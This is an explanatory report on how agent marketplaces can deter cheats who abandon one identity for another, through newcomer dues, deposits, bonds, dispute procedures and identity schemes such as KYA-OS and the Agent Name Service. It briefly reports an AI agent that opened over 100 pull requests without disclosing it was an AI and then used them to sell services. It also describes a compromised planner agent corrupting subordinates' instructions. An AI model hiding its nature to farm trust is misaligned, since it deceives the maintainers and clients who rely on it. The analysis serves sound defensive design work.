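A subtler rule could raise the dues when there had been more defections. In the same population, about ten players defect by accident in every period, and one deliberate defection hardly changes the total. A player considering cheating can therefore ignore its effect on how others will treat newcomers in the next period. This is the first step of Friedman and Resnick's proof. Because the threat of collective punishment doesn't deter an individual player, veterans must, on average, do enough better than newcomers to outweigh the gain from cheating. *An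 Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for a wide class of large games in which one player's action barely affects what the others observe.

The second step is to find how to create that difference with the smallest loss in total payoff. When a veteran defects against a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, so the gap between them widens by 3 while their combined payoff falls by 1. Making newcomers start with small deals among themselves is less efficient, because nobody else receives the value they lose. An arrangement with an average payoff clearly above 1 − α/(2 − α) would contain too few defections to create the necessary gap, and at least one newcomer would do better by cheating.

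The proof applies when α is below 0.3, mistakes are rare, and the population is large enough that some still happen in every period. It also assumes that names are free. A community might do better by charging for names or limiting each person to one.

### Dues when there is no record

Agents may also deal with each other where nobody keeps a shared record. Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, study players who can leave a partner at any time and find another who knows nothing about them. They consider this setting especially relevant to AI agents such as trading bots, which may hide their identity more easily than people.

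In the main example, each partner in a pair can earn 4, 5 or 8 per round, depending on how far they trust each other. At the highest level, a player who cheats earns 14, a gain of 6. Suppose each new pair spends one round at 4 and one at 5 before moving up to 8. A player who starts again with somebody else then loses 4 in the first round and 3 in the second. This total of 7 is more than the gain from cheating, so both partners stay honest. If new pairs skip the middle round, a player who starts again loses only 4. That player can then alternate between earning 4 with a new partner and cheating that partner for 14, which averages 9 per round, more than the 8 from honest cooperation.

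Berker and Conitzer call the early rounds "hazing" and prove that, for very patient players, the total payoff lost to hazing must exceed the gain from betrayal. Both partners lose this payoff, and nobody else receives it. A shared record at least lets a veteran keep a good reputation when a partner cheats, and deal with other veterans without starting over.

The partners can't always share the loss equally. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) gives an example in which lasting cooperation earns each player 99 per round. The smallest sacrifice that protects this cooperation is a single bad round in which one player gets 5 and the other gets 50. One player therefore gives up 94 and the other 49, although both have the same options. Clients and agents have different options, so a platform has to decide which side should bear more of the risk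 in early deals.

### Adapting to recent strangers

Dues penalise every newcomer, even when hardly any of them are cheats. Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, proposed treating strangers according to how recent strangers had behaved. In a file-sharing network, each player would track the ratio r of the service strangers had provided to the service they had consumed. The player would help the next stranger with probability r, or always if r was 1 or more.

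The rule keeps only the ratio, r, so that old behaviour counts for less over time. It assumes that services provided (p) and consumed (c) add up to a constant k, which was 10 in the simulations. Each time a stranger provides or consumes a service, the player updates r in two steps.

1. Recover the two counts from the ratio, with c = k/(1 + r) and p = c × r.
2. If the stranger provided a service, set r to (p + 1)/c. If the stranger consumed one, set r to p/(c + 1).

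Suppose r starts at 1, so both counts are 5. One stranger who takes a file reduces r to 5/6, or 0.83. After five takers in a row, r is 0.45. If the next stranger provides a file, r rises to about 0.60.

Feldman and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated network. A player gained 7 from receiving a file and lost 1 by providing one, so full cooperation was worth 6 per round. At the start, a third of the players always cooperated and a third always defected. The rest reciprocated, helping each player according to how much that player had given compared with what it had taken. Players gradually switched to strategies that seemed to earn more. The defectors took a new identity after every transaction, so they always looked like newcomers.

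When the reciprocating players helped every stranger, cooperation collapsed. Refusing every stranger worked if all players could see a shared history, but failed if each knew only its own dealings, because two honest strangers would refuse each other and never begin to cooperate. With private histories, the adaptive rule did much better than blanket refusal. With shared histories, the two did equally well until turnover reached about 10 per cent of the population per round, and above that rate blanket refusal was slightly better.

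The likely reason is that a steady stream of honest newcomers keeps r high, which benefits the defectors who arrive with them. Feldman and colleagues think file-sharing networks are unlikely to have such high turnover, since other parts of the network would fail first. Turnover might be that high in agent markets, because some agents exist for only seconds.

Feldman and Chuang suggest that adaptive policies can avoid unnecessary social costs. This doesn't contradict Friedman and Resnick's theorem, because the simulated players only drifted towards strategies that seemed to work. In a large, generous population, one player who understood the rule could exploit it indefinitely, since a single cheat would hardly move anybody's ratio. An attacker with 1,000 keys could do more damage, because each player keeps a private ratio. The attacker could approach 1,000 generous players at once, using a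 different key for each, and get a file from every one of them before any ratio fell.

Gupta and Singh (2013), in *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network*, adjust the starting score instead. They first show that if the starting score is fixed and the average reputation is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, newcomers can start no higher than 0.036 for cooperating to be a better strategy than whitewashing. Under their formula, a newcomer with that score would have about 10 per cent of its requests granted, compared with about 62 per cent for an average member.

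Under their proposal, the starting score is higher when there seems to be less whitewashing. The network estimates the amount of whitewashing by comparing the number of new arrivals with its expected growth and with the number of members who leave in good standing. It counts members who leave with low scores as potential whitewashers. Some of them will have left for good, so if many honest beginners fail and leave, later newcomers could start with lower scores.

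### What a new name cost on eBay

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports a controlled experiment that measured how much worse buyers treated new seller names. The researchers worked with John Swanson, a vintage postcard dealer with a feedback score above 2,000. Swanson created seven new seller names and prepared 200 matched pairs of postcard lots. He listed one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established name and the other under a new one. The goods, service and starting prices were the same, so differences in skill or stock couldn't explain the results.

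The established name sold 63 per cent of its lots and the new names sold 56 per cent. The researchers estimated that buyers were willing to pay the established seller 8.1 per cent more, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 18 per cent. *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2003), the working-paper version, put the gap at 7.6 per cent. Past customers may account for some of the gap. Counted lot by lot, people who had already left feedback for Swanson's established name made up 24 per cent of its bidders and 11 per cent of the new names' bidders.

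The new names earned between 5 and 17 positive comments during the experiment, and this had no measurable effect on the price gap. A dozen good sales were evidently not enough to finish paying dues. Even so, the dues were small. At $1.20 a lot, twelve sales cost a new seller about $14 in lower prices, roughly the price of one lot. That might discourage a seller from cheating on a single lot, but not from collecting payment for twenty lots and disappearing. (This rough sum leaves out the lots that didn't sell.)

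A second experiment compared new names that had one or two negative comments with new names that had none. Across 35 matched pairs, 14 lots sold under the names with complaints and 16 under the others, with no measurable difference in what buyers would pay. The sample was small, and the complaints came from accounts with no feedback of their own. Resnick and colleagues' main guess is that most buyers looked only at the total score and never clicked through to the comments, in which case a seller would not need to switch to a new name to escape complaints.

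The experiment fits Friedman and Resnick's prediction that buyers will put unknown sellers at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that buyers feared returning cheats. They may have expected beginners to be less competent. The experiment also shows how easily one seller can pass for several. Swanson ran eight shops at once for twelve weeks, and no one told the researchers they had noticed.

### Agents that wait, multiply and pay automatically

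In Friedman and Resnick's model, a player has one name at a time and suffers a real loss by starting again under a new one. An agent's principal may be able to avoid much of that loss.

Some systems treat newcomers worse only until their identities reach a certain age. eBay put a sunglasses icon beside a new member's name for the first 30 days, and a marketplace for agents could similarly refuse large jobs to keys less than a month old. A month of small jobs is a hardship for a human seller with rent to pay, but a principal loses nothing by registering fifty keys today and leaving them unused until they are old enough.

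Running agents in parallel weakens dues that take time, even when an agent has to do jobs under each new key. A principal can build up spare keys while its other agents carry on earning, then switch to a spare on the day of a theft. It must still meet the dues for each spare, so dues don't become useless. But it avoids the interruption to income that may be the worst part of starting again for a human bookkeeper. Dues that cost money on every job, such as lower fees, are weakened less than dues that only take time.

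Software can also do the work that earns a newcomer trust. Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that an AI agent called Kai Gritun opened more than 100 pull requests (proposed changes to other people's code) in two weeks. Well-known projects accepted some of them, although the agent hadn't disclosed that it was an AI. It then emailed maintainers to offer paid services, citing the accepted changes as proof of its competence. According to a CSO Online report reposted on longform.social, the security company Socket called this "reputation farming", but the changes weren't malicious and had passed human review.

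Unpaid contributions are a traditional form of dues in open-source software, and they also produce something useful. They discourage cheating only to the extent that they burden the contributor. A hundred contributions might take a volunteer months of evenings, while an agent's principal pays mainly for computing. Projects could ask for more contributions, but that would be harder for honest human beginners than for agents.

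Patience can also do harm if agents can choose which parts of their history to show. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players keep their whole record or abandon all of it. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) lets players erase individual results, as when a restaurant bribes a customer to remove a bad review. Because players can erase results, their prospects never get worse, and only the chance to improve them can motivate good conduct. Players lose that incentive once their record is about as good as it can usefully be. Those who stay in the market long enough spend most of their time with such a record and almost never cooperate.

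Pei's theorem also holds when players can choose which of their past results to show, as an agent with signed credentials could. But it depends on records that don't reveal how many deals a player has made or when. A register that published each agent's total number of jobs would reveal missing results, so the theorem would no longer apply.

Turnover among agents is hard to predict because honest ones become newcomers again whenever a register resets their records. The formula for the average payoff still works if α is replaced by the total share of newcomers, including agents with newly reset records. Suppose agents stay for 100 periods on average. Without resets, the average payoff is 0.995 and each agent loses about 0.5 units over its life. If the register has a 1 in 11 chance of resetting each surviving agent's record every period, newcomers make up 10 per cent of the market. The average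 payoff then falls to 0.947, and the lifetime loss rises to about 5.3 units.

The model also fixes the gain from cheating at one unit, whereas Gatta and colleagues expect it to grow with an agent's reputation. Suppose the bookkeeping agent had to accept $20 less on each of its first 50 jobs. Replacing its key would then cost $1,000 in dues, which could deter a theft of $500 but probably not one of $20,000. The platform could raise the dues to match the largest advance a client might pay, but then many honest beginners couldn't afford to start. It could instead cap each agent's advances at less than the dues it has already paid, which would protect clients but keep honest agents out of large jobs for a long time.

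## Making a new identity expensive

Dues cost newcomers money indirectly, through worse terms on their first jobs. A platform can instead charge directly for each new name. If the charge is high enough, a new name costs a cheat more than it gained by cheating, and established traders can treat newcomers well from the first day. Friedman and Resnick point out that a payment is less wasteful than slow registration, because somebody receives the money, while nobody benefits from the lost time.

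### Rich and poor newcomers

Friedman and Resnick first consider sharing the fees equally among everyone who took part in the previous period. Suppose 100 newcomers join a market of 1,000 players in each period and pay $50 each. Every player then receives $5 a period and, over an average stay of ten periods, recovers the full $50. But someone who expects to leave after two periods recovers only $10, and others may stay just to collect the payments. Agents would make this second problem worse, since a principal could keep hundreds of them active with trivial deals.

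If the platform keeps the fees or gives them to charity, nobody has a reason to linger, but differences in wealth become a problem. Friedman and Resnick give each player a weight for how much a unit of money matters to them, which is 1 for poor players and 0.01 for wealthy ones. A tenth of the players leave in each period. The calculation below uses the payoffs from their game.

1. A player who cheats gains 1 now and has a 90 per cent chance of still being in the market next period, when it will need a new name.
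2. A wealthy player feels only a hundredth of the fee. To deter this player, 0.9 × 0.01 × the fee must be at least 1, so the fee must be at least 111.
3. A poor player earns 1 per period for an average of ten periods, and so will pay at most 10 to join.
4. A fee of 111 therefore keeps out every poor player. A fee of 10 lets them in, but a wealthy cheat expects to lose only 0.09 by paying it again, against a gain of 1.

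No single fee works for both groups. With this turnover, one fee can deter everybody and exclude nobody only if the poorest players value money at most nine times as much as the wealthiest do. If players stayed for 100 periods on average, the limit would be 99 times, because a poor player would have longer to earn back the fee. Entry fees therefore suit markets where participants stay for a long time better than markets where they come and go quickly. The gap in wealth between a student with one agent and a bank with thousands could easily exceed either limit. Friedman and Resnick add that the usual remedy, charging customers different prices, isn't available here.

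### Getting the money back

A deposit, or stake, avoids part of this problem because the platform returns it to an agent that leaves in good standing. Unlike an entry fee, it also deters a cheat who plans never to return.

In the example, a deposit of 100 would deter the wealthy players. An honest poor player who left that sum with the platform for ten periods would lose only what the money could have earned elsewhere. At 0.5 per cent per period, the loss is 5, and joining is still worthwhile. At 2 per cent, the loss is 20, and poor players stay out again. They would also need to have 100 available to deposit.

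Friedman and Resnick mention deposits only in a footnote, noting that a central authority has to decide whether a player has misbehaved. A fee needs no such decision, which they consider an advantage on the internet, where many people distrust central authorities.

### When a planned betrayal pays

Fixed fees, deposits and dues all stop deterring theft once clients trust an agent with large enough sums. Gatta and colleagues model the choice between keeping a good reputation and sacrificing it for profit.

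In the model, an agent's reputation has a level, F, and a depth, M, both between 0 and 1. The level is how well clients rate the agent, and the depth is how much evidence supports the rating. Together they determine the volume of business clients give the agent, which in the simulations is the square root of F × M. At a level of 0.9, an agent with a depth of 0.01 attracts a volume of about 0.09, while one with a depth of 0.81 attracts about 0.85, nine times as much.

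The other quantities appear in the table, with invented values for the bookkeeping agent.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Volume entrusted to the agent in one period | Varies |
| θ | Share of v that the agent can take by cheating | 0.8 |
| f | Fee for honest work, as a share of v | 0.05 |
| κS | Stake that a cheat loses, as a share of v | 0 or 0.5 |
| a | Cost per period of tying up one unit of stake | 0.02 |
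| κR | Fixed cost of starting again after cheating | 10 |

An agent that cheats takes θv, loses its stake of κSv, and pays κR to start again. An honest agent earns fv and bears a cost of aκSv for tying up the stake. It also pays for the effort of doing the work well, but this can be left out, since it only makes honesty less attractive. Cheating therefore earns more in the current period whenever

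[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v > κR.

Suppose starting again costs $1,000. Without a stake, the bracket equals 0.75, and cheating earns more than honesty once the volume exceeds about $1,333. With a stake of half the volume, the bracket falls to 0.26 and the break-even volume rises to about $3,846. At that volume, a cheat takes $3,077, loses a stake of $1,923 and pays $1,000 to start again, which leaves $154. An honest agent earns a fee of $192 and pays $38 to keep the stake tied up, which also leaves $154.

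Raising the fixed cost of a new identity only delays the theft. If starting again cost $2,000, the break-even volume without a stake would double to $2,667, and a patient principal would build the agent's reputation for longer before stealing. A stake that grows with the volume can remove the one-period gain. In this example, it has to be at least 77 per cent of the volume.

### Counting future income

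Gatta and colleagues call this comparison myopic because it ignores what the agent would earn later. How much a cheat gives up depends on how quickly a new identity can win business. If the new identity immediately earns as much as the old one did, the agent's future income is the same whether or not it cheats, and the one-period condition is correct. If the new identity never attracts any work, the cheat loses all its future fees.

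The model applies a discount factor, β, to future income. If β is 0.9, a dollar earned next period is worth 90 cents now, and a steady income of one dollar per period is worth ten dollars in total. The table shows the volume above which the bookkeeping agent gains by cheating, assuming an honest agent's reputation stays the same.

| Stake as a share of volume | New identity recovers at once | New identity attracts no work |
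|---|---|---|
| None | $1,333 | $3,333 |
| 25 per cent | $1,980 | $10,000 |
| 50 per cent | $3,846 | Cheating never pays |

Most agents will fall between the two columns. Cheap ways of faking a record move them towards the left-hand column. *Anduin* (2026), a proposal for a reputation system in agent marketplaces, cites a cost of $0.0027 for manipulating the median reputation in active markets. A principal who has spare keys with good records is also close to the left-hand column.

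A better reputation raises both what an agent can take now and what its future fees are worth. When reputations change slowly, temptation grows with reputation if

(θ − κS)(1 − β) > f − aκS,

and shrinks if the inequality is reversed. In the example without a stake, the left side is 0.08 and the right side is 0.05, so the most trusted agents are the most dangerous. A stake above 37.5 per cent of the volume reverses this. So does raising β to 0.95, which makes the future fees worth more than everything the agent could take. Gatta and colleagues link β to how often clients arrive, with frequent business bringing it closer to 1. Reputation should therefore work better for an agent that does small jobs every day than for one that handles a large payment twice a year.

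A stake doesn't always reduce the temptation to cheat. A cheat loses the stake once, but an honest agent pays to keep it tied up in every period. If that costs a per period for each unit of stake, the honest agent's total cost per unit is a/(1 − β). This exceeds the cheat's loss of 1 if a is greater than 1 − β, and raising the stake can then increase the temptation for an agent with a large volume. With β at 0.9, a would have to be more than 10 per cent per period.

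Even so, Gatta and colleagues prove that a higher stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat when reputations don't change and a is less than f. Under these conditions, whenever the stake has the perverse effect, the agent's future fees are worth more than the whole volume it handles, so it still has a strong reason to stay honest. The proof doesn't apply if tying up the stake costs more than the fee brings in. Honest work then loses money, and a large enough stake might encourage cheating. The researchers leave that case for future work.

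### Results from the full model

The formulas above assume that one period's work barely changes a reputation. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full problem numerically, using 300 values each for the reputation's level, its depth, and the agent's effort. In their main setting, an agent could take 70 per cent of the volume or earn a 6 per cent fee, and starting again cost 0.05 on a scale where the largest possible volume was 1. They measured the share of combinations of level and depth at which the agent would do better by cheating.

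This share generally fell as the stake rose, and it was smaller when the agent valued the future more. When reputation changed very slowly and β was 0.9, temptation increased with reputation if there was no stake. According to the formula, a stake of about 14 per cent of the volume should reverse this, and in the simulations large enough stakes eliminated cheating. The formula became less accurate as each period's results affected reputation more. Temptation then stopped rising with reputation everywhere, so a platform that gives heavy weight to recent work can't rely on the simple rule.

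In the model, agents were also generally less inclined to cheat if they had to start again under a new identity than if they could continue under the old one with a lower rating. An old identity keeps the depth of its record, which still attracts business. A platform that responds to a theft with just one bad rating may therefore deter less than one that bans the account, even if the thief can register again. However, the model fixes in advance whether a cheater keeps its old identity or starts a new one, while a real principal can choose whichever is more profitable.

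Stakes also affect the quality of honest work. Gatta and colleagues prove that if an agent never cheats, a larger stake never leads it to put in more effort and may lead it to put in less. Each additional unit of business requires more stake and so brings less profit, which gives the agent less reason to build a reputation through good work. Effort also tends to fall as the agent's rating improves, because there is less to gain from improving it further. It tends to rise with the depth of the record, because a deeper record makes a good rating more valuable. They conclude that a platform should set the stake as low as it can while still preventing betrayal.

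### Traitors in simulations and on eBay

Feldman and colleagues simulated agents that build up a reputation and then betray it, using the same kind of file-sharing network in which they tested policies towards strangers. In these 2,000-round simulations, cooperative players kept their identities when they switched to taking files without providing any. These "traitors" represented both players who deliberately changed sides and honest players whose identities somebody had stolen.

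When the network kept every player's full history, cooperation thrived until one player turned traitor after 600 rounds. The traitor's old record kept earning it files, and its score rose. Other players copied it, and cooperation eventually collapsed. When the network kept only recent history, players quickly detected traitors, and cooperation stayed high.

Keeping only recent history limits how long a traitor can keep cheating, because old successes no longer outweigh new failures. It does not prevent the first theft, which may be the only one the principal needs. In the simulation, each betrayal gained only a single file, so traitors had to cheat many times to profit. A short history also lets a cheat repair its record sooner, so losing a good record matters less.

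There is some evidence that human sellers behave worse before they leave a market. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that eBay sellers received more negative feedback just before they exited than their career average. Sellers who planned to cheat buyers and then leave would produce this pattern, but so might sellers whose businesses were failing and who shipped late or answered fewer messages. Some of the sellers may also have reopened under new names.

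Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that eBay sellers with worse reputations were more likely to exit. This suggests that a good name was worth more to most sellers as a source of future sales than as a way to cheat buyers and leave, although sellers with bad names also had less to lose by leaving. Agents that hold large sums for clients could differ from eBay sellers in how much they can steal and how easily they can start again.

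### The cost of tying up capital

In the bookkeeping example, a stake of half the volume costs an honest agent 1 per cent of the volume in each period, out of a 5 per cent fee. That assumes the platform catches every cheat and takes the whole stake. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, assumes instead that the system catches 80.5 per cent of cheats and confiscates a third of their stake. A cheat then loses about 27 per cent of its stake on average, so the stake must be about 3.8 times the gain from cheating to deter it.

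Under the same assumptions, the bookkeeping agent would have to lock up 1.9 times the volume to keep the expected loss from cheating at half the volume. Its capital cost would rise to nearly 4 per cent of the volume, leaving it with about a quarter of its fee.

*AgentCity* also requires a stake of 10 per cent of a mission's value to register each agent, so an attacker with ten agents has to lock up the mission's full value. But if locking up money costs 2 per cent per period, an attacker who went undetected for one period would pay only 2 per cent of the mission's value and get the stake back.

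*Anduin* objects that deposits make participants lock up capital and agree on a convention before they can deal with each other. It also argues, persuasively, that heavyweight schemes cost too much for very small payments. An agent paying a fraction of a cent for a piece of data can't negotiate a deposit each time. *AgentValve* instead uses a network of trust between agents to limit how much a buyer can lose.

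The cost also depends on which asset is locked up. Gatta and colleagues note that stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, are expensive to lock up because their owner could have lent them out. An asset with fewer other uses, or one that earns interest while locked, costs less. It still has to be valuable to the owner, or confiscating it won't deter anyone.

Honest agents without capital could pay someone else to guarantee their conduct. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) compares this with the performance bonds that insurers provide for building contractors. For jobs in which an agent handles a client's funds, it proposes adding collateral and an underwriter to the usual escrow, in which a neutral party holds the payment until the agent finishes the work. With an underwriter, a poor principal wouldn't have to raise the whole stake. But the underwriter would want to know who the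 principal was and how its earlier agents had behaved, so a newcomer with no history might pay a high premium or find no underwriter.

Larger deposits don't always provide more protection. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system in which an agent's operator posts a bond to pay for damage. In simulations, a bond of half the maximum payout left 6,260 units of harm uncompensated, and a bond equal to the maximum payout left 4,760. Bigger bonds brought no further improvement, because the cap on each payout still applied. As the bond increased across the tested range, the share of it in use fell from 67 to 3 per cent.

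The extra money helps when many actions go wrong together. A bond of ten times the maximum payout covered bursts of up to eight failures but not a burst of sixteen. Since copies of an agent tend to share its faults, one bad update could produce hundreds of claims on the same day.

### Deciding who has cheated

Bindschaedler and colleagues try to settle as many claims as possible without anyone's judgement. Before an agent acts, a contract specifies what it may affect, how to undo the damage, what evidence will count, and how to calculate the payment. Suppose an agent deletes too many rows from a client's database. The system first restores a saved copy. The operator's bond then covers the lost rows and the downtime, up to $1,000, based on records signed by the company that runs the database. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, the claim goes to arbitration.

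The scheme excludes leaks of private data, damage to reputation, and irreversible transfers of money, because the parties can't reliably limit or repair these harms. The theft on job 201 would probably be excluded. Escrow is a better safeguard there because it lowers θ by keeping the client's money out of the agent's reach. ERC-8183, an Ethereum proposal from February 2026, has the client pay into escrow, where the money stays until an evaluator judges the work and decides whether to release it.

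Even a claim with good evidence needs somebody to check it. In the bonded system, a claim for compensation succeeds automatically unless someone challenges it within a set period. The challenger puts up a bond, loses it if the claim proves valid, and wins the claimant's bond if the claim proves false. If both bonds are $100 and checking the claim costs $20, challenging is worthwhile only for someone more than 60 per cent sure that the claim is false. Small claims may therefore attract no challengers. In the simulations, losses were about five times as high when false claims went unchallenged. When challengers colluded, the system had a false-rejection rate of 58 per cent.

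These results come from artificial workloads, and disputes over real money may turn out differently. In the simulations, an ordinary central escrow service with the same payment rule reduced uncompensated harm by as much as the blockchain system did. Deposits can therefore work without a blockchain if everyone trusts the company holding the money. A blockchain may also be too expensive for small claims. Under one set of assumed network charges, settling an undisputed claim would cost $278, more than a quarter of the $1,000 maximum.

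When the quality of work is a matter of opinion, other proposals rely on panels or repeated tests. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), an agent posts a stake before starting a job, and the client can dispute the result by posting a matching bond. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. If an error is found after the dispute period, the agent's reputation still falls, but it keeps its stake. This is a serious limitation for bookkeeping, where a client may not discover a mistake until a tax inspection years later.

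*SYLVA* (2026), a design for a market of AI agents, randomly checks 5 to 10 per cent of jobs and has three other agents replay a job whenever a client rejects the result. An agent that makes up figures without the client noticing has at most a 10 per cent chance of being caught on each job. Deterring it would require a stake of at least ten times what it gains by faking the job, even if the market confiscated the whole stake.

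*SYLVA* also describes how an attacker could use these checks against honest agents. In a chain of agents, a compromised planner can send deliberately corrupted instructions to the specialists under it. Their results then fail the checks, and they lose their stakes for the planner's misconduct. Such mistaken penalties are another cost of honest work. If the bookkeeping agent had a 1 per cent chance per period of wrongly losing a stake of half its volume, the expected loss would be a tenth of its fee. At 5 per cent, it would be half the fee.

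## Tracing a new identity to its owner

A marketplace that knew who owned the new bookkeeping key could turn away the thief from job 201 and welcome everyone else. It would have less need for dues and large deposits, which also burden honest newcomers. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* (Bucci, Caballero and colleagues), a draft from an industry group, the Decentralized Identity Foundation, compares an agent's identifier to the serial number of a car that rear-ended yours. The number is of little use to you, because you want to know who is responsible.

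A platform can ask principals to prove who they are before their agents start work. It can also look for clues that a new identifier and an old one have the same owner, such as a shared bank account.

### Checking the principal's papers

In verified registration, the platform, or an identity company it hires, examines the principal's passport or company documents and may compare a face scan with the passport photo. It then keeps one file listing every key the principal registers. If a principal who has committed theft signs up again with a new key, the platform finds the old complaint in that file. The principal loses some privacy, even if the platform never publishes the name.

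To evade this check, the principal has to use stolen documents or pay somebody else to register. If the platform checks only the company, the principal can form a new one, which in many countries costs at most a few hundred dollars. A platform that uses this check rarely blames newcomers for someone else's misconduct, but it shuts out those who lack accepted documents or live in countries the identity-verification company doesn't cover.

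### Signed permission and KYA-OS

A platform that has verified a principal still needs to know which agents act for that principal. In signed delegation, the principal signs a statement that names the agent's key and lists what the agent may do. Any service the agent contacts can check the signature.

KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) is a specification built on this idea. Vouched, an identity-verification company, donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026, according to the foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026). In early demonstrations, agents bought goods for consumers, and the shop could check which agent was buying, for whom, and with what permission. The foundation's *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF* lists three proofs an agent must present: its own DID, a credential identifying the person behind it, and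 the signed delegation.

An agent can pass authority to a helper, but never more than it has. Cancelling one delegation cancels every delegation that depends on it. A chain of delegations starts with what the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *KYA-OS* calls a "Responsible Party". However, Vouched says in its documentation that its software checks only a single delegation and can't yet follow a whole chain. If the bookkeeping agent hired a helper, which hired another, a client couldn't use that software to trace the last helper back to the principal.

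Even a complete chain proves only that the holder of one key gave permission to the holder of another. It leads to an accountable owner if someone reliable has checked who holds the first key. KYA-OS has three conformance levels. The lowest accepts existing web logins, the middle one requires DIDs and signed delegations that the signer can revoke, and the highest adds permanent audit records. As the foundation describes them, these levels don't measure how carefully anyone checked the person's identity, so each service has to decide which credential issuers to trust.

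A thief can create a new DID for free, then look for a careless issuer or ask a friend to sign a credential. An honest newcomer with a credential from an unfamiliar issuer may look just as suspicious. An innocent principal could also be blamed for what someone does with a stolen key. Bucci and colleagues doubt that agents built on language models can keep a private key from someone who asks cleverly enough, so they would store identity information where the agent can't reach it. They also advise against banning agents from passing on permissions, because people get around such bans by sharing keys, and then no one can tell from the logs who did what.

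A chain of responsibility can work without giving everyone in it a globally known identity. A client holds the firm it hired responsible, and the firm holds its subcontractor responsible. Portable reputation needs more than this, because a second marketplace has to recognise the firm as the same one that worked in the first.

### Domain names and the Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties each agent to an internet domain name, such as books.example.com. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent registers.

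1. The principal submits a domain name, a version number for the software, an address where others can reach the agent, and a certificate request.
2. A registration authority asks the principal to add a particular record to the domain's settings or a file to its website. Only somebody who controls the domain can do this.
3. The agent gets one certificate for its domain and another for this version of its software.
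4. The authority enters the registration in a public log, which accepts additions but no alterations.

Any change to the software requires a new version number and a new certificate, but the domain stays the same, so a reputation service can keep one history for books.example.com and show when version 1.1.0 replaced 1.0.0. This would help with the upgrade problem if the principal declares the change. The log proves which version the principal declared, but the agent may be running something else.

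The minimum ANS registration proves only that the registrant controls a domain name. Courtney and colleagues describe a company's agent that is about to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, when an attacker has set up a look-alike domain with a valid certificate. They note that the usual kind of certificate shows only that someone controls the domain. The minimum registration relies on the same evidence, so the attacker could register too. A principal can add proof of identity, such as a Legal Entity Identifier (a standard code for organisations). This is optional but improves the agent's score.

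Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, goes further and says that ANS lets every business verify who operates an agent and whether its ownership has changed. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to the standard. A business can verify who operates an agent only if the agent's principal supplies more than the minimum information.

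The claim about ownership is also too strong. The authority rechecks control of the domain at each renewal and new version. A monitoring service watches for changes in the domain's registered owner, and the authority looks for a different operator registering under the same name. If control has changed, the authority must revoke the old registration. Sine imagines a supplier buying the agent that a customer uses to choose suppliers, keeping its software and domain, and nudging it to recommend the supplier's own products. If the supplier bought the whole company that owned the domain, the registered owner could stay the same, and all three checks could miss the sale.

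A thief can avoid an old domain's record by buying another domain for perhaps $10 a year, or can use a new name under the same domain for free. Relying parties could treat all names under one domain as belonging to one owner, but hosting companies may put thousands of customers' agents under a single domain. An honest new customer would then be blamed for complaints about other customers' agents. Courtney and colleagues provide separate fields for the hosting platform and its customer, but the customer field is optional.

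Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes the ANS specifications as drafts under active development and leaves the rules for what a verified agent may do to each application.

### Government work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), is about how organisations should identify and control agents that can act inside their systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses and is planning a demonstration project. This work may not help much with a stranger's agent in an open marketplace,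 because a company usually knows who runs the agents it has let into its own systems. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Courtney and colleagues cite it as a sign that verifiable agent identity will become mandatory. That reads a lot into the article, since a company can comply without revealing who owns the agent.

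These schemes cover only agents that identify themselves. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that an agent working in its user's browser may look exactly like the user. Loosemore proposes checking whatever evidence an agent provides and also limiting the actions themselves, such as by capping spending and requiring fresh confirmation from the user before anything irreversible.

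### Clues from payments and behaviour

When principals won't identify themselves, a platform can look for links they didn't mean to reveal. If the old and new bookkeeping agents send their earnings to the same bank account, they probably have the same owner. A marketplace can check this in its own payment records, and anyone can follow transfers on a public blockchain. But an owner can break the link by opening a new account or by moving money through a large cryptocurrency exchange, which costs little more than the transfer fees. Exchanges pay many customers from shared wallets, so a careless investigator could mistake two unrelated customers for one owner. Agents that receive income through the same payment company could look linked for the same reason.

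A platform can also compare how agents write, set prices or make mistakes. A principal can disguise an agent by changing its prompt or model, but the larger problem is that agents with different principals often behave alike, because most agents run on a few model families, as Hu and colleagues note. Suppose 100 of 10,000 newcomers are returning cheats, and a test catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The test would flag 90 cheats and 495 innocent newcomers.

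### Chameleon trucking firms

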